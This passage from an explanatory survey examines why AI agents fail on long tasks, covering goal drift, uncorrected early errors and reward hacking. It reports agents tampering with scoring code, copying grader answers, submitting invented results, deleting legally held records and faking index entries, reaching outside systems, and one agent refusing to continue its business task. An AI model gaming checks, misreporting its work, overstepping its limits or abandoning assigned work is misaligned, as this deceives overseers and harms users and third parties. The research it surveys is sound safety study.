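An agent can also drift from its overall goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to invest in greener companies. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted toward the green stocks, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed essentially no drift.

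The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The newer models had stayed on course over 30 steps of their own, so the content of the history mattered more than its length.

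Inherited drift is difficult to classify because an agent that states the correct goal and then acts against it looks misaligned, while the details often suggest confusion. In a related experiment, agents were instructed to minimize emissions at first and then switch to profit. Many put new money into profitable stocks but never sold the green ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. When they left that requirement out of a similar test, GPT-5-mini drifted too, so part of what looks like a change of goal can be a misreading of the task. Drift was worse when the first phase lasted 32 steps instead of 16, but a longer first phase may also leave more green stock to sell.

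In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered after taking over a run that had drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues think this was mainly because the task was simpler.

### Breakdowns that length does not explain

Several experiments with agents suggest that long inputs aren't the main reason long runs fail. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the number of dependent steps in a task from 2 to 32 and, separately, padded or compressed the context. Converted into odds, its results show that each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the natural context, 33% with padding and 50% with compression. Padding made agents somewhat less successful overall but did not make their success fall faster as steps were added. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), where coding agents made a series of dependent repairs, success fell as the series got longer, even among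 runs with similar amounts of text in context.

An earlier study, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), had agents run a simulated vending machine business with $500 in starting cash and a $2 daily fee. Each decision was simple, but a run could last 2,000 messages, and the agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it saved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, against $844 for the one human who tried, but every model had some runs that failed.

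Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped making sales. They found a correlation of only 0.167 and concluded that a growing input can't be the whole explanation. The correlation is weak support, because it rests on averages for nine models and rises to 0.81 when one outlier, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is removed. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that full memory causes breakdowns, since a model that does less each day both fills its memory later and gets through more days. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the memory had filled, which is also when an agent begins to lose the oldest part of its history. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the 30,000-token memory was well within what these models could accept, and that agents still deteriorated with a 10,000-token memory. However, agents with larger memories did worse.

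In the logs, the trouble began when agents read the expected delivery date in an email, assumed the goods had arrived that morning, and got an error when they tried to stock the machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded by declaring the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. When told to continue its mission, it refused, saying the business no longer existed. That refusal followed from a mistake about what time of day a delivery would come, though it looks like disobedience when taken alone.

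Uncorrected early mistakes seem to be common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The runs were typically between 9 and 33 steps long, so agents were ignoring contrary evidence well before they had a long history to read.

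## Cheating on hard tasks: what reward hacking shows about intent

Lost rules and uncorrected mistakes explain much of what goes wrong in long runs, but they don't explain well why an agent would stop working on its task and try to exploit the scoring program instead. METR's 2025 note *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes o3 doing this on programming and machine-learning tasks. In some runs, o3 tampered with the code that measured its performance. In others, it found answers already stored in the scoring program and submitted them as its own.

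### What METR saw in o3

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks of very different lengths. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take eight hours, it was over 43 times as common, at roughly 30% of runs. If the risk of cheating per step were constant, length alone would explain this gap only if RE-Bench runs had about 50 times as many steps as HCAST runs. METR also notes that on RE-Bench the agent could see the code that scored it, the tasks were harder, and METR used different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of length.

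METR's view that o3 understood what users wanted rests partly on o3's own answers. After one hack, METR asked whether the solution fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered no 10 times out of 10, so it could evidently tell that this hack was unwanted. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered yes. Asking afterwards also has the same weakness as Kruthof's recall questions, because it draws the model's attention to the user's intention, which the model may not have been considering when it acted.

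A better test is to tell the model what the user wants before it starts. METR tried five prompts, with 20 runs of each. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

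Each run changes the rate by five percentage points here, so the differences between prompts could easily be chance. But o3 still hacked in most runs after being directly asked not to, and forgetting is an unlikely explanation for a rate that high. However, "do not cheat" doesn't specify what counts as cheating, and a model that saw its trick as a clever optimization could have thought it was complying.

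METR was unsure about two cases. In the task that forbade certain programming operations, the models may have forgotten the restriction. Repeating it just before they wrote their code would help to settle that. In the other case, a model seems to have mistakenly believed that the answers had been supplied for it to use. Testing this would require telling the model that the answers belonged to the scoring program and seeing whether it still used them. If it stopped, the original failure was incapacity, even though the log would look the same as one from deliberate cheating.

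### Why cheating takes up more of the long successes

Agents in 2026 still cheat on long tasks, which is why METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours. That share can rise with task length even if agents become no more inclined to cheat, because they succeed honestly less often. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 5% of its runs, whatever the task. On short tasks it also succeeds honestly in 80% of runs, so cheating accounts for 5 of every 85 successes, or 6%. If its honest success rate falls to 20% on long tasks, cheating accounts for 5 of every 25 successes, or 20%.

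By the same arithmetic, an agent that honestly completes a quarter of its tasks longer than eight hours would reach METR's 16% by cheating successfully in just under 5% of runs. Finding out whether long tasks make agents more prone to cheat would require the rate of cheating across all runs, including failed ones.

Cheating can make a time horizon estimate almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the model a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success gives a horizon of over 270 hours, and excluding those runs gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400). METR considers none of these a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Part of the problem is that only five of the suite's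 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so decisions about a few tasks can change the estimate greatly.

The three figures differ because a run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting such a run as a failure gives the length of task that Sol completes honestly when it is free to cheat, which may be well below what it can do.

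### How agents account for their cheating

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same behavior in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat in some runs. An automated monitor identified the attempts and may have missed some.

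When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, and AISI suggests that some may have misunderstood the rules. That is plausible in tests where the agent must attack one computer but not the one it is running on. Misunderstanding is less plausible in other runs, where the model wrote in its chain of thought about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. But models often wrote nothing about whether they were cheating, so the lack of such reasoning isn't evidence that a model misunderstood.

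Models' written reasons don't settle the question of intent either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks that all had an honest solution. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, typically that the hack was a sensible way to save effort. In one run, o3 had to pick certain records out of a large log. It looked through the task's folders, found a file meant for the grader, and copied the answers in two steps instead of the roughly eight needed to solve the task honestly. The instructions didn't mention the file, so o3 might have thought it was fair to use. But o3 was capable of doing the task, because it solved it honestly once Thaman removed the file.

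DeepSeek-R1-Zero's behavior in one run is harder to excuse. It was supposed to train a small model and report that model's accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission, worked out that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted made-up results with an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

Some measures of reward hacking don't separate cheating from inability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. *SpecBench* counts the difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking. This gap grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size, and it was larger for weaker models.

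One would expect both patterns from incapacity. Larger programs have more parts that must fit together, and a weak programmer can get each part working without managing the whole. One submission plainly cheated: its 2,900-line "compiler" looked up the answers to the visible tests. But we can't tell from the size of the gap how many other submissions cheated.

### Whether being stuck leads to cheating

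Incapacity and misalignment can both contribute to the same failure. On this account, an agent that can't finish a task honestly looks for another way to get the score, and its training influences whether it takes one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern. In the incidents METR reviewed, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

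Researchers can test the first half of the account by making honest work harder while leaving the opportunities to cheat unchanged. Thaman did this by adding data and decoys and tightening the limits on time and memory. Reward hacking rose in all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The harder versions also took longer, with a typical honest solution needing 23 tool calls instead of 12. If the risk of cheating were the same on every call, the extra calls alone would raise o3's rate to about 21%, so o3 may have cheated more only because it had more chances. The models that rarely cheated are better evidence for an effect of difficulty. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.9% to 4.1%, whereas the extra calls alone would have raised it to 1.7%, though rates this low are based on very few cheating runs.

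Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Cheating increased moderately up to four steps, jumped at five and then leveled off. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader scores it against hidden criteria. A steady accumulation of cheating with each step would not explain the jump.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid ways to cheat inside text games and automatically recorded when a model used one. Across three games with five levels of difficulty, most models cheated more as the games got harder. In one of the games, Wordle, the harder levels allowed fewer guesses, so the harder games were also shorter. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

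Length had a separate effect in those games. Three models each played ten rounds of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier rounds. They often took several rounds to find the hidden solution, and after cheating once, they almost always cheated again. A longer run gives an agent more time to find a way to cheat, even if its motives stay the same.

Agents may also cheat when they aren't stuck, simply because it is less work, as o3 seems to have done with the log. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software jobs that run for hours, attempts to cheat used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same job. Agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 jobs audited, although none of the attempts earned any reward.

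### The part training plays

The evidence that training affects cheating comes mostly from comparing related models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of Thaman's tests, compared with 0.6% for V3.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings, where much of the training took place, and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase reflects greater capability rather than greater inclination to cheat, because the earlier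 models couldn't get far enough to cheat in some of the more complicated settings.

Rogero describes more direct evidence from an experiment on o3. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, fine-tuned the model on assumptions about what its users, its developers and the grading program preferred. When human instructions and the grader conflicted, o3 strongly favored the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. This is close to the definition of misalignment used for the billing agent, since it concerns which of two known preferences the model follows.

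If being stuck were the only cause of cheating, stronger models would cheat less on any fixed set of tasks, because they get stuck less often. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of training explain much of the variation. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with one developer's models as an exception, and one by Zhao and colleagues that found the opposite. The mixed account fits all of these results, but this is weak support for it, because one can attribute almost any difference between models to their training. Experiments that change one condition for the same model are more informative.

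### When the task is impossible

Impossible tasks have already led to some of the most serious incidents. A configuration error made one of AISI's tests unsolvable, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve security problems, some of which no model had ever solved.

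In a controlled experiment separate from Unfinished-Bench, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*) gave four models three office tasks that nobody could complete within the rules. In one, the agent had to bring a store of records under its size limit, but the only way to free enough space was to delete records under a legal hold. In all three tasks, the agent could stop and report the problem. In half of the unsupervised runs, the instructions told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and the software prompted it to continue up to six times when it tried to stop.

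The added pressure raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The tasks were equally impossible with and without it, so inability can't explain the difference. The clearest case was GPT-5.6 Luna, the one commercial model, which broke no rules in 48 runs on these impossible tasks without the added pressure but broke them in 27.1% of runs with it.

For the three open models, violations may have increased because the models had more chances to commit them. On a separate set of optimization problems, the same pressure raised their tool calls from 12.8 to 32.5 per run. If tool calls rose by a similar proportion here and the risk per call stayed constant, their violation rate would rise from 38.9% to about 71%, close to the observed 68.8%. Extra chances don't explain Luna's increase from zero as easily.

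The study tests only part of the mixed account. It has no solvable versions of the tasks, so it can't show how much being stuck contributes to cheating. The pressure came from prompts, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that persistence learned in training has the same effect.

Not every violation is good evidence of misalignment, either. An agent could take a user's insistence on finishing as permission to override a rule in a document. The scoring was based only on the final state of the files, so it doesn't show whether an agent had read the rule. Still, some runs are hard to explain as confusion. One agent deleted records that were under the legal hold, then put their entries back in the index with invented details, which would pass a check that tested only whether the entries were there.

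Lee and colleagues also varied how a simulated user behaved while the agents were under pressure. The open models broke the rules in 65.3% of runs when the user told them to carry on because it trusted them, and in 41.7% when the user kept asking whether they were confident in what they had just done, and why. These questions never mentioned the rule, but they may have led some agents to notice that they had overlooked it, or made others expect to be caught.

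One further test helps a little with that choice. An instruction to keep notes on the basis for each decision reduced violations from 51.4% to 35.4% when no user was present. Since nobody was there to catch the agents, some of them had probably been careless, although an agent might expect someone to read its notes later. Carelessness doesn't explain every model's results. The open model gpt-oss-20b kept the notes in all 48 of its runs and still broke the rules in 54.2% of them, the same rate as before.
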